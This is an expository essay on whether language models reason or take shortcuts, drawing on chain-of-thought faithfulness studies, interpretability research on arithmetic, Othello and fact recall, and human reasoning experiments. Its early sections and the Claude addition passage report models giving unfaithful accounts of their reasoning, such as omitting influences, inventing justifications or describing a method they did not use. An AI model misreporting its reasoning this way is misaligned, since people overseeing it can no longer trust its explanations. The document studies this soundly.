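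The experimenters planted the influence in those tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unmentioned influences in ordinary questions. They asked 15 models questions and their reverses, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the answers are "no" and "yes".

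Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that the river is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it wrote in its chain of thought that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Each argument looks passable on its own, but the model couldn't have reached both by applying a single standard, and it didn't mention a preference for "no" in either.

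Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fit the model's general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question. Of 4,834 pairs, the share counted as unfaithful was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small budget for extended reasoning. A larger budget slightly raised Claude's rate, because on some questions the output contained made-up reasons instead of a refusal to answer.

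The test detects only large contradictions, and a model that used the same unmentioned shortcut for both questions would pass, so the result does not show that 99.96% of Claude's chains of thought were faithful. The contradictions it does detect may not come from unfaithful reasoning, because a change of wording can change which facts a model recalls. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain all of them, partly because they found traces of the bias inside the models before the chain of thought began. In a separate test on hard maths problems, models reached a correct answer by an illogical step and presented the result as proved. When asked about that step separately, the same models classified it as illogical.

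### Changing a step to see what follows

A more direct test is to interfere with the chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting it off after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point. If the answer no longer changes, the remaining sentences probably didn't produce it. In a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, reported by Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on open models' answers to maths questions. Those steps may just be redundant. If a person works out a sum and then checks it, removing the check wouldn't change the total or show that the first calculation was fake.

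Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, altered single digits in the steps that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B wrote while adding three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model might write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. If someone changes the second 511 to 611, a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. Across the steps they tested, the model used the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the finished total, it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

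This seems to suggest that the model did not use much of the chain to reach its answer, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their experiment. The correct 511 was still in the text just before the altered number, so a careful reader would also have distrusted the 611. When the model could continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 cases the researchers labelled by hand. In two cases it carried the error through to a wrong total. In the other 14 it reached the right total by adding a step that explained the error away or by ignoring what it had written.

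To test whether altering the text changed how the model reached its answer, the researchers also altered the number inside the model, at different layers. When they changed it in the middle layers, the model usually followed the altered number, but when they changed it in the earliest or latest layers, the model mostly kept to the original answer. They infer that the early layers detect an inconsistency and keep the later layers from using the altered number. A model may therefore stop relying on a written step that it would have used if nobody had altered it. If so, the 39.3% understates how much the model normally uses its steps.

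Training may determine whether a model uses its steps at all. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained three-layer networks on two million short calculations such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

18 − 19 is −1, which becomes 96 because the numbers wrap around at 97. After training on error-free examples, a network could get every answer right either by subtracting 19 from the written 18 or by working only from the original expression. Changing the written step to 50 − 19 shows which method the network uses, since the first gives 31 and the second still gives 96.

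Networks trained on clean examples used the written step, probably because subtracting two numbers is simpler to learn than multiplying and then subtracting. The researchers then put random errors into a share of the written steps. The networks kept using the steps until that share passed a threshold, which depended on how many errors the prompts contained. Above the threshold, they increasingly ignored the steps. At moderate levels of noise, a network used the steps at some points in training and ignored them at others, with a period of greater uncertainty in between. In a blog post about the study, Zhong suggests that clean written reasoning might turn a pattern-matching model into one whose answers depend on its steps. He hasn't tested this beyond these small networks.

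A network that ignores its written step may still calculate its answer properly. If it works out 2 × 9 − 19 from the prompt, its answer changes whenever those numbers change, as a genuine mechanism requires. The written step is unfaithful only because it played no part in that calculation. A person can also solve a problem one way and explain it another. Conversely, a chain of thought could faithfully report a shortcut, such as "it's only 50 metres, so walk".

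### How much does a correct chain of thought add?

Suppose a model answers "drive" and writes that the car has to be at the car wash. A model that used this fact might mention it 95% of the time. But a model that always recommends driving might also mention it 60% of the time, because it is the obvious reason to give for driving. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, so someone who started at even odds would become about 61% confident that the model used the fact. These percentages are invented, but the ratio will be small whenever the right reason is also the most familiar one to give. The gift card question had a ratio of 19 under similar assumptions.

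A correct chain of thought is better evidence when the model couldn't have answered without it. In Kurtulush's test, Llama-3.1-8B solved 63% of the competition maths problems with written steps and 5% without, so more than nine in ten of its correct answers depended on writing something. Dots can't replace a long sequence of dependent steps, so on such problems the text has to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. If those results are correct and the problem is new, the model has probably used at least some of them, although the last step can still come from elsewhere, as with GPT-4's "STAY".

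A model may need only a single pass to settle on "drive" in the car wash question, so the best way to test whether its answer depends on the chain of thought is to edit the chain of thought. An experimenter could insert "the car is already at the car wash" and see whether the model then recommends walking.

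## Does looking inside the model settle the matter?

If an answer doesn't depend on the written steps, the process that produced it must be somewhere in the network's internal values. The philosopher Alex Grzankowski thinks that anyone who wants to know whether a model is intelligent should look there in any case. His *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024) criticises a report by Sébastien Bubeck and others at Microsoft, who concluded from GPT-4's performance on a wide range of new tasks that the model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski doubts that tests designed for people suit machines. He also objects that an unintelligent process can produce intelligent-looking answers, so how a system carries out a task matters as well as what it outputs.

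Bubeck's group could reply that GPT-4, unlike Block's machine with its stored conversations, copes with requests nobody anticipated. Grzankowski answers with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on neighbouring islands and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus is flexible and keeps learning, but Grzankowski thinks it doesn't know English, because the signals' meaning has no effect on how it handles them.

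To explain how meaning could have such an effect, Grzankowski draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead, and the animal gets to eat whenever this state makes it raise its arm. Over time, the state comes to control the arm because it occurs when fruit is there, and Dretske would then say the state represents fruit. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, but it switches on the boiler only because an engineer arranged it that way. When software trains a network, no engineer chooses what each internal state stands for, so Grzankowski thinks a network could acquire representations of its own.

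He admits that Dretske's theory is controversial and that he can't fully define intelligence. He also goes too far in calling the study of outputs "wrongheaded", since Pfungst exposed Clever Hans without examining the horse's brain. But a test of outputs can't distinguish between two processes that give the same answers, and researchers can examine the inside of a network far more easily than a horse's brain.

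### Finding a computation by interfering with it

A network's internal values are long lists of numbers, and nobody can see what they do just by reading them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to identify the computations inside trained networks, often start by looking for values that vary with something of interest. They may train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a fact from those values. If the probe is right on new inputs, the values contain information about the fact, but the network may not use that information to produce its output.

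Researchers test whether the network uses the information by predicting how the output should change if a component's activity changes, then changing that activity and running the network. They can switch the component off (ablation) or give it the activity it had on a different prompt (activation patching). Pfungst did something similar when he put blinders on Hans to see whether the horse needed his sight.

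Grzankowski discusses two results of this kind. One concerns GPT-2 Small, a model with about 117 million parameters. Given an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model completes it with "Mary". Researchers traced this to a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform a task. The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Nothing in it represents who is giving and who is receiving, or the fact that people don't usually give things to themselves. Grzankowski concludes that the process is closer to mechanical pattern matching than to thinking.

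In the terms used here, the circuit follows a shortcut, and once we know the shortcut, we can write a prompt that should defeat it. In "John and Mary were at home. John was thirsty, so she gave a bottle of milk to", the right answer is "John", the repeated name, but a model that relied only on this circuit would answer "Mary". A tester who saw only the outputs might never have thought to try that sentence. Sceptics can therefore look inside a network to find specific shortcuts to test.

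The other result involves Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. A team trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without showing it a board or the rules. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that the network learned to produce legal moves even in games that began with an opening the team had left out of training. A probe could predict from the network's internal values whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When the team altered those values as if a disc had changed colour, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

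Whether a move is legal depends on the state of the board, so a network that relies on a representation of the board has a genuine mechanism for this task. Grzankowski calls this a real spark of intelligence, if the finding holds up. He reached opposite verdicts on two networks that both give good answers, based on the same kind of research.

### An exact method for addition

Addition is a useful test case because every sum has one right answer and several known methods lead to it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Their numbers wrapped around at 113, so 55 + 71 gave 13 instead of 126. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

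At first the network memorised the training pairs, and it soon got all of them right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

By then it was adding numbers as rotations around a circle. Each number a corresponds to an angle of 360° × a/113, so 55 is about 175.2° and 71 is about 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The network stores the sines and cosines of these angles and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

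cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The number k sets how many times the numbers go around the circle. With k = 1, near misses would score almost as well as the right answer, and 14 would get 0.998 in the example. The network therefore does the calculation at five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer, 13, would get a total of 5 and 14 would get about −2.

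Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95%. This is strong evidence for a real mechanism, because the answer depends on both numbers and the same steps work for pairs that were not in the training data.

In this network, the circuit for rotation formed before accuracy on new pairs rose sharply, and the jump came when training removed the memorised answers. For a while, then, the network contained both a memorised list and a general method, so it would have been wrong to assume that it had to be either cheating or calculating.

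*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. So we can't assume that a method found in one network is used in another just because both get the sums right.

### Many partial rules

A network trained only to add is under little pressure to learn anything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four general language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. They gave a model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on "21 + 17 =". They judged that the component mattered if this made the right answer less likely or the other prompt's answer more likely. The circuit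 they found this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the arithmetic prompts.

They then looked at individual neurons, the smallest units in these layers. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for good performance. Most of them responded to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction result between 150 and 180 or an even first number. When a neuron responds, it makes the answers that fit its pattern slightly more likely. For 226 − 68, the model answers 158 because many neurons make that answer more likely at the same time.

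If this explanation is correct, switching off one type of neuron should reduce accuracy most on the sums that fit its pattern. On average it did, and accuracy on those sums fell by 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because neurons of other types still supported the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues then used the numbers in each prompt to predict which neurons mattered. Switching those off reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't fit.

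Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation, and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". This is mostly not cheating by the definition used here, because the rules respond to the numbers that determine the answer and the output changes when those numbers do. But each rule covers only part of the problem, like "drive if the load is heavy", and the rules together may not favour the right answer. When Llama 3 got a sum wrong, it had at least as many relevant neurons as when it got one right, but they gave the right answer too little support.

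The exact method for modular addition also adds up several scores, none of which is enough alone. The trigonometry guarantees that those scores all reach their maximum at the right answer, while the rules in Llama 3 have no such guarantee. So whether a process is a shortcut depends on which partial results the network combines and how reliably they single out the right answer, not simply on whether it combines them.

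One weakness of the study is that people chose the categories of rule. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if its activity overlapped enough with the pattern they expected, and they acknowledge that the model may organise its arithmetic in ways that don't match human categories. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they couldn't simply add digit by digit as people do on paper. A model that reads each digit separately might learn something closer to that method.

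### A rough total and a last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The model's neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features". Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. The researchers traced which features affected which others, then checked their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

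When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so combining the paths gives the exact total whenever the rough estimate is off by less than five.

The last-digit path includes something like a small stored table, since the model has memorised that 6 and 9 give 5. People who add on paper have memorised that too. The model uses the feature for 6 and 9 in very different contexts. For example, it is active when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Someone who had only memorised the answer to "36 + 59" could not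 use it to date a journal. The model's use of one step in so many kinds of problem is good evidence for a genuine mechanism, although the rough estimate makes it less exact than carrying.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers had traced a different one inside the model. Like the small networks that ignored their written steps, Claude did calculate the answer but gave an unfaithful account of how.

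### From Dallas to Austin

Much everyday reasoning combines facts rather than numbers. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it added "Austin". Claude may have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it may have associated Dallas directly with Austin because the two names occur together in many texts.

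The researchers found features for Texas that were active between the question and the answer. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", Claude named things that weren't capitals. In the most telling experiment, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

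If the answer had come only from a link between the words "Dallas" and "Austin", changing the state represented inside the model shouldn't have made it give another state's capital. A sceptic could still describe the process as two associations, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but that would leave out the role of "capital", which combines with whichever state is active. On functional accounts, applying one relation to different contents in this way is a mark of inference, though Boghossian would require more.

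But the model also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step process and the shortcut were operating at the same time. The swap doesn't measure how much each normally contributes, because the experimenters decide how strongly to activate the new features. For some replacements that weren't US states, they had to activate them more strongly before the answer changed.

We also can't infer from this example how often Claude works in steps. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from the successes. The replacement model doesn't match Claude perfectly. It also takes as given which earlier tokens Claude attends to, and that may be much of what needs explaining in a question like the car wash one.

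### Where did the model learn it?

Another way to separate memorisation from a general procedure is to ask which training documents affected an answer. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues investigated whether models draw on documents that state the answer or on documents that show how to work it out. The most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer, while those for simple maths problems usually didn't and tended to demonstrate a relevant method instead.

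This fits what researchers have found inside the models. Someone who wants the capital of Texas needs a document that names it, but they can learn to add two numbers from examples with other numbers. The finding counts against the idea that models add by memorizing each sum. But a model could learn either an exact method or a large collection of partial rules from the same worked examples, so knowing which examples it learned from doesn't tell us how it adds. Researchers also have to estimate each document's influence, because they can't retrain a large model without each document in turn.

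### A mix of mechanisms

The network that added by rotation and the one that named Austin each contained a general procedure alongside a simpler shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this is typical, and that we should ask which mechanisms produced a particular answer rather than where language models as a class belong on a scale from parroting to understanding.

They distinguish three kinds of understanding that such mechanisms can support. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, as an earlier Claude model did with a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects concepts into facts or keeps track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with the board. It has principled understanding if it has a compact procedure that covers many facts,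 as the network for modular addition does. None of these requires consciousness or a view about one's own reasons, so a philosopher who thinks understanding requires more could accept all the findings and still deny that the model understands.

These abilities exist alongside memorised text and crude rules. Even Othello-GPT, Grzankowski's best example, uses many local rules. One applies only when a player moves to square A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Some of its neurons track how far play has progressed and favour edge squares late in the game. In the last few moves, the network also seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough.

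The better mechanism doesn't always determine a model's answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on logical arguments in which a model had a circuit that processed their form correctly, but other circuits, which responded to whether the statements were plausible, could override it. The model was less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an argument about apples and edible fruits, although both are valid. Someone who saw only its mistakes might conclude that the model couldn't follow the form of an argument at all.

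Something similar may explain why distance still affected the scores in the car wash sweeps. The network would produce that pattern if it added the effects of two mechanisms, one that responds to the errand and another that responds to distance. A single mechanism that gives distance too much weight would also produce it.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the mixture weakens our reasons to trust a model, because even a long record of right answers doesn't show whether they came from a few sound principles or many shallow rules. This seems right for unfamiliar questions, where the shallow rules are most likely to fail. It's less of a worry when several imprecise mechanisms correct one another, as they do when Claude adds numbers. Some evidence also suggests that researchers can separate the parts of the mixture. In a study that Beckmann and Queloz cite, removing the weights that mattered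 only for particular inputs suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts but largely preserved logical reasoning.

### When several explanations fit

All these conclusions assume that researchers have identified the right computation. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues argued that several internal explanations can fit the same network. The same underdetermination made tests of outputs hard to interpret, and it arises in two ways.

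Researchers may disagree about which parts of the network produce an answer. Suppose that Claude has two paths from Dallas to Austin, one direct and one through Texas, and would still answer "Austin" if someone cut either one and left the other. One team could show that the direct path was enough to produce the answer, and a rival team could show the same for the path through Texas. Each team's explanation would work but be incomplete.

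Researchers may also agree on which part of the network matters but disagree about what it represents. Suppose a component in some model is active for car washes, tyre shops and garages, and switching it off changes the advice from "drive" to "walk". The component might represent the need to have the car at the destination, or only that the errand concerns a car. Both readings predict this result. To tell them apart, researchers need an errand that concerns the car but doesn't require it to be there, such as renewing its insurance at an office 50 metres away. They therefore still need to design good families of prompts when they look inside the network.

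Sutter and colleagues raised a more general problem, also in 2025. To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a translation that specifies which internal values correspond to which steps. If they can use any translation, they can read almost any algorithm into a network.

The clearest example is a network that has memorised all 12,769 sums from the modular addition task, with a separate internal record for each pair of numbers. A researcher who believes that the network rotates numbers around a circle could write a codebook that gives every record an angle. The record for 55 and 71, which add up to 13 modulo 113, would get the angle for 13. To test the theory, the researcher changes that angle to the one for 23. Under the codebook, this means replacing the record with one for a pair that adds up to 23, such as 3 and 20. The network has never rotated anything, but it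 outputs 23 as predicted because the researcher added up each pair when writing the codebook.

### Which restrictions would help?

One remedy is to allow only simple translations that work the same way for every input. In a network that really adds by rotation, moving the total ten places around the circle is the same operation whichever two numbers the network started with. In the memorising network, the researcher has to look up a new record for each pair. Many researchers impose this kind of restriction by requiring a probe to be linear, so it can only multiply the internal values by fixed weights and add them up. A linear probe can do much less of the computation itself than an arbitrary codebook can.

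Othello-GPT shows both the benefit and the drawback of this restriction. Linear probes at first failed to find the board, and only more complex ones succeeded. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the resulting doubt with a climate simulation that has no variable for jet streams. A suitable program could find jet streams in it, but we wouldn't say that the simulation understands them. Later researchers used linear probes to look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and could read almost every square correctly. This is much better evidence that the network itself keeps track of the board. But it also shows that a simple probe can fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong thing. Some networks may also store information in forms that no linear probe can find.

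The network has to use a fact, as well as contain it in a form we can read. Beckmann and Queloz report that two philosophers, Yetman in 2025 and Williams in 2026, have proposed criteria that require this. On these criteria, an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and the network exploits it in a way that explains its success. Othello-GPT meets the causal condition because changing the stored board changes which moves the network makes. The criteria would rule out information that the network contains but ignores, but they wouldn't by themselves rule out the codebook, because replacing a record changes the memorising network's answer. They therefore work best together with a limit on translation.

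Researchers should also settle their interpretation before they see the results. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, which left less room to choose labels that fitted the outcome. Running a control also helps. When the team that trained Othello-GPT applied the same analysis to random transformations of the moves, it still found a faint board-like arrangement, so the method may have created part of the pattern.

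The most demanding test is to replace the network's own computation with the proposed algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues replaced their network's scores for possible answers with scores from the trigonometric formula, the already tiny error on new pairs fell by about four-fifths. Nobody can yet run this test on a model's advice about an errand, because nobody has a formula for it.

Researchers can tell a genuine mechanism from cheating without knowing the model's complete algorithm. For the car wash question, they could look for activity that represents the need to have the car at the destination, using prompts about tyre shops and garages to establish what the activity represents. They would check that it stays low for errands that don't require the car, such as buying a gift card or insurance, and then suppress it in the car wash prompt. Suppose this changed the advice from "drive" to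 "walk", while the model still recommended driving to carry a heavy load. Several algorithms might fit that result, but in all of them the answer would depend on the fact that makes it correct.

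## Does the same doubt apply to people answering questions?

When a friend tells you to drive to the car wash, you don't ask to examine her brain before accepting that she worked it out. But people take shortcuts too, and some defenders of language models think this undermines the charge of cheating. They make three different claims:

- People mostly match patterns as well. If that isn't reasoning, nobody reasons, and if it is, models reason too.
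- Whatever standard we use to decide whether something reasons, we must use it for people and models alike.
- Researchers should give people the same prompts before they treat a model's mistakes as a sign that it doesn't reason.

If the claim about pattern matching were true, there would be little point in asking whether an answer came from a genuine mechanism. Demanding a single standard is less drastic, because it would rule out only the arguments against models that also count against people. Giving people the same prompts would show how to interpret a model's score, and the results could favour either side.

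### Do people only match patterns?

Commenters on *LLMs can't reason?*, a 2023 Language Log post about GPT-4, raised the same doubt about people. One wondered how much text people produce without much reasoning. Another suspected that even research in mathematics is almost entirely imitation. A biology teacher wrote that ChatGPT's answers to hard problems closely resembled those of her B students, who she thought were mostly searching the web and associating words. Another reader objected that reasoning is usually ordinary, such as seeing black clouds and deciding to bring the washing in.

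The blogger Scott Alexander developed the idea in a reply to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. Marcus had argued that GPT-3's failures on simple questions showed it had no model of the world, and that more text would not give it one. Alexander put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. He argued that a five-year-old has all the parts of the brain that an adult has, and uses the same processes less well.

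Alexander also cites the Soviet psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander concludes that logic isn't built into the human mind. He suspects that the brain starts by predicting patterns, and that some people later develop logical reasoning from this, with education and concentration. He says he is close to 50-50 on whether world models develop this way.

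One child is a small sample, and the peasant's answer has another explanation. He added that he would believe a man of 60 or 80 who had been there and seen a white bear. He apparently would not accept Luria's premises on Luria's word alone, which takes some reasoning about evidence.

Alexander's reply still works against Marcus. If foolish mistakes proved that GPT-3 had no model of the world, they would prove the same about the child. But human error can't show that models reason, because things that don't reason also make mistakes. Tossing a coin to answer the car wash question gives the wrong answer half the time, and Clever Hans failed at sums when nobody present knew the total.

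Even if human reasoning develops from pattern matching, it may become something more. The small network that learned to add by rotation began by memorising sums, but we wouldn't call its final method memorisation. We would still have to find out whether a particular model had made a similar transition.

### When logic conflicts with belief

If people only matched patterns, the logic of an argument shouldn't affect whether they accept it, except where it coincides with something familiar. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) separated the two influences using syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion.

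Suppose no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap. It follows that some addictive things aren't cigarettes. Suppose instead that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are. The same conclusion sounds true, but it no longer follows, because both premises could be true even if every addictive thing were a cigarette.

Evans and colleagues asked students whether such conclusions followed from the premises. Half of the arguments were valid, and half of the conclusions were believable. The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind.

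| | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (24 students) | 92 | 92 | 46 | 8 |
| Second experiment (64 students) | 86 | 66 | 62 | 13 |
| Third experiment (32 students) | 91 | 67 | 53 | 6 |

We can measure these students' selectivity as we did for models on minimal pairs, by subtracting how often they accepted invalid arguments from how often they accepted valid ones. In the first experiment, they accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, so their selectivity was 0. A system that ignored logic and accepted anything plausible would have scored the same. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones, a selectivity of 38 percentage points, so logic did affect their answers.

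Clearer instructions didn't remove the bias. In the third experiment, the researchers stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage. The students answered correctly about 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 43% of the time when they conflicted.

The students also didn't divide into those who reasoned and those who didn't. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one, nine also accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected that one, eight accepted the other. Evans and colleagues infer that logical and non-logical processes compete within the same person. This resembles the model in which circuits that responded to plausibility could override one that followed an argument's form.

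These results contradict the claim that nobody reasons, since the students' answers partly tracked validity. They also show that a standard is too strict if it disqualifies a system whenever irrelevant content affects its answers, because none of these groups of students would have met it.

### Knowing a fact without using it

Most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", though they know that it was Noah who took them. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) describe the original study in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. In that 1981 study, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but participants still gave the expected wrong answer 52.3% of the time across four such questions, despite knowing the relevant facts. They no longer made the mistake when the name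 was "Nixon". People evidently check the name, but only closely enough to notice one that is far out of place.

Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 participants. In the first, students answered 20 altered questions and 20 normal ones, and could always choose "can't say". They still gave the tempting answer to 49% of the altered questions. Some may not have known the facts, because a separate group from the same student population knew only about 70% of them. In later experiments, the researchers paid people for correct answers, which reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort does not fully explain it.

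People who say "two" resemble a model that can say why a car wash needs a car but still recommends walking. In both cases, a familiar association decides the answer while a known fact goes unused. Relying on association can still be sensible. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* found that people fell for the illusion less when the question was in a hard-to-read font, but they also gave fewer correct answers to the normal question about Noah. They were relying less on their first association, which was usually right.

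People can also be wrong about why they gave an answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, they preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, no shopper mentioned the position, and almost all denied its influence when asked directly.

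Models that leave a planted hint out of their chains of thought do something similar. If we accept that people can reason without accurately reporting how they did it, an unfaithful chain of thought isn't enough to show that a model didn't reason. We can learn little about reasoning itself from the stocking study, however, because the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair.

The syllogism experiments are more relevant, because Evans and colleagues recorded what students said about their answers. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it did. The premises may have guided the students who mentioned them, or the students may have decided first and then looked for a justification. Evans and colleagues think both happened. Researchers who read a model's chain of thought also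 have difficulty telling whether the stated reasons led to the answer or were found afterwards to justify it.

### What did people say about the car wash?

Opper, the company that tested 53 models on the car wash question, also commissioned a poll of people. Rapidata, which collects human feedback online, asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two choices. Wunderlich reports that 71.5% chose "drive", the correct answer. GPT-5 did about as well, answering correctly in seven of its ten runs, and only seven of the 53 models did better.

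The poll comes from a vendor with a product to promote, and its result is hard to interpret even if we accept the figures. Wunderlich describes the participants as having "two buttons and no time to think". If everyone who didn't work out the answer chose at random, half of them picked "drive" by luck, and only 43% worked it out (43% plus half of the remaining 57% makes 71.5%). If they all went by the short distance instead, the full 71.5% worked it out. Every model had to give reasons, but nobody asked the participants for theirs, so we can't tell how many worked it out.

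The poll also doesn't show that a typical person is as unreliable as GPT-5, because each person answered only once. The result would be the same if 71.5% of people were always right and the rest always wrong, or if everyone were right 71.5% of the time. GPT-5, by contrast, changed its answer from one run to the next.

The poll refutes the idea that people find the question trivial, but it can't distinguish people who used the requirement from people who prefer driving, because the pollsters didn't also ask about a gift card. The human raters for CORE-100 answered both halves of each pair, and their high selectivity is better evidence that people use such requirements.

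### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on 30 riddles from the internet and on altered versions, with a few words changed in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and still leaves on Friday, and the solver has to explain how. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. A solver who responds only to the form of the question will look for a trick in both.

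The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, and requested one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model graded the answers, and a person who independently graded 240 of them gave mostly the same grades. One hundred adults each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones on paper at Princeton University, with no time limit.

The table shows the averages and four of the models. The last column gives the results of a memorisation check, explained below.

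| | Genuine riddles | Altered versions | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |

Across both kinds of question, the models averaged 67.9% and the people 65.8%. These similar averages don't show that models and people failed on opposite kinds of question. Looking for a trick accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, while taking the riddle literally accounted for 57.6% of people's errors on genuine ones.

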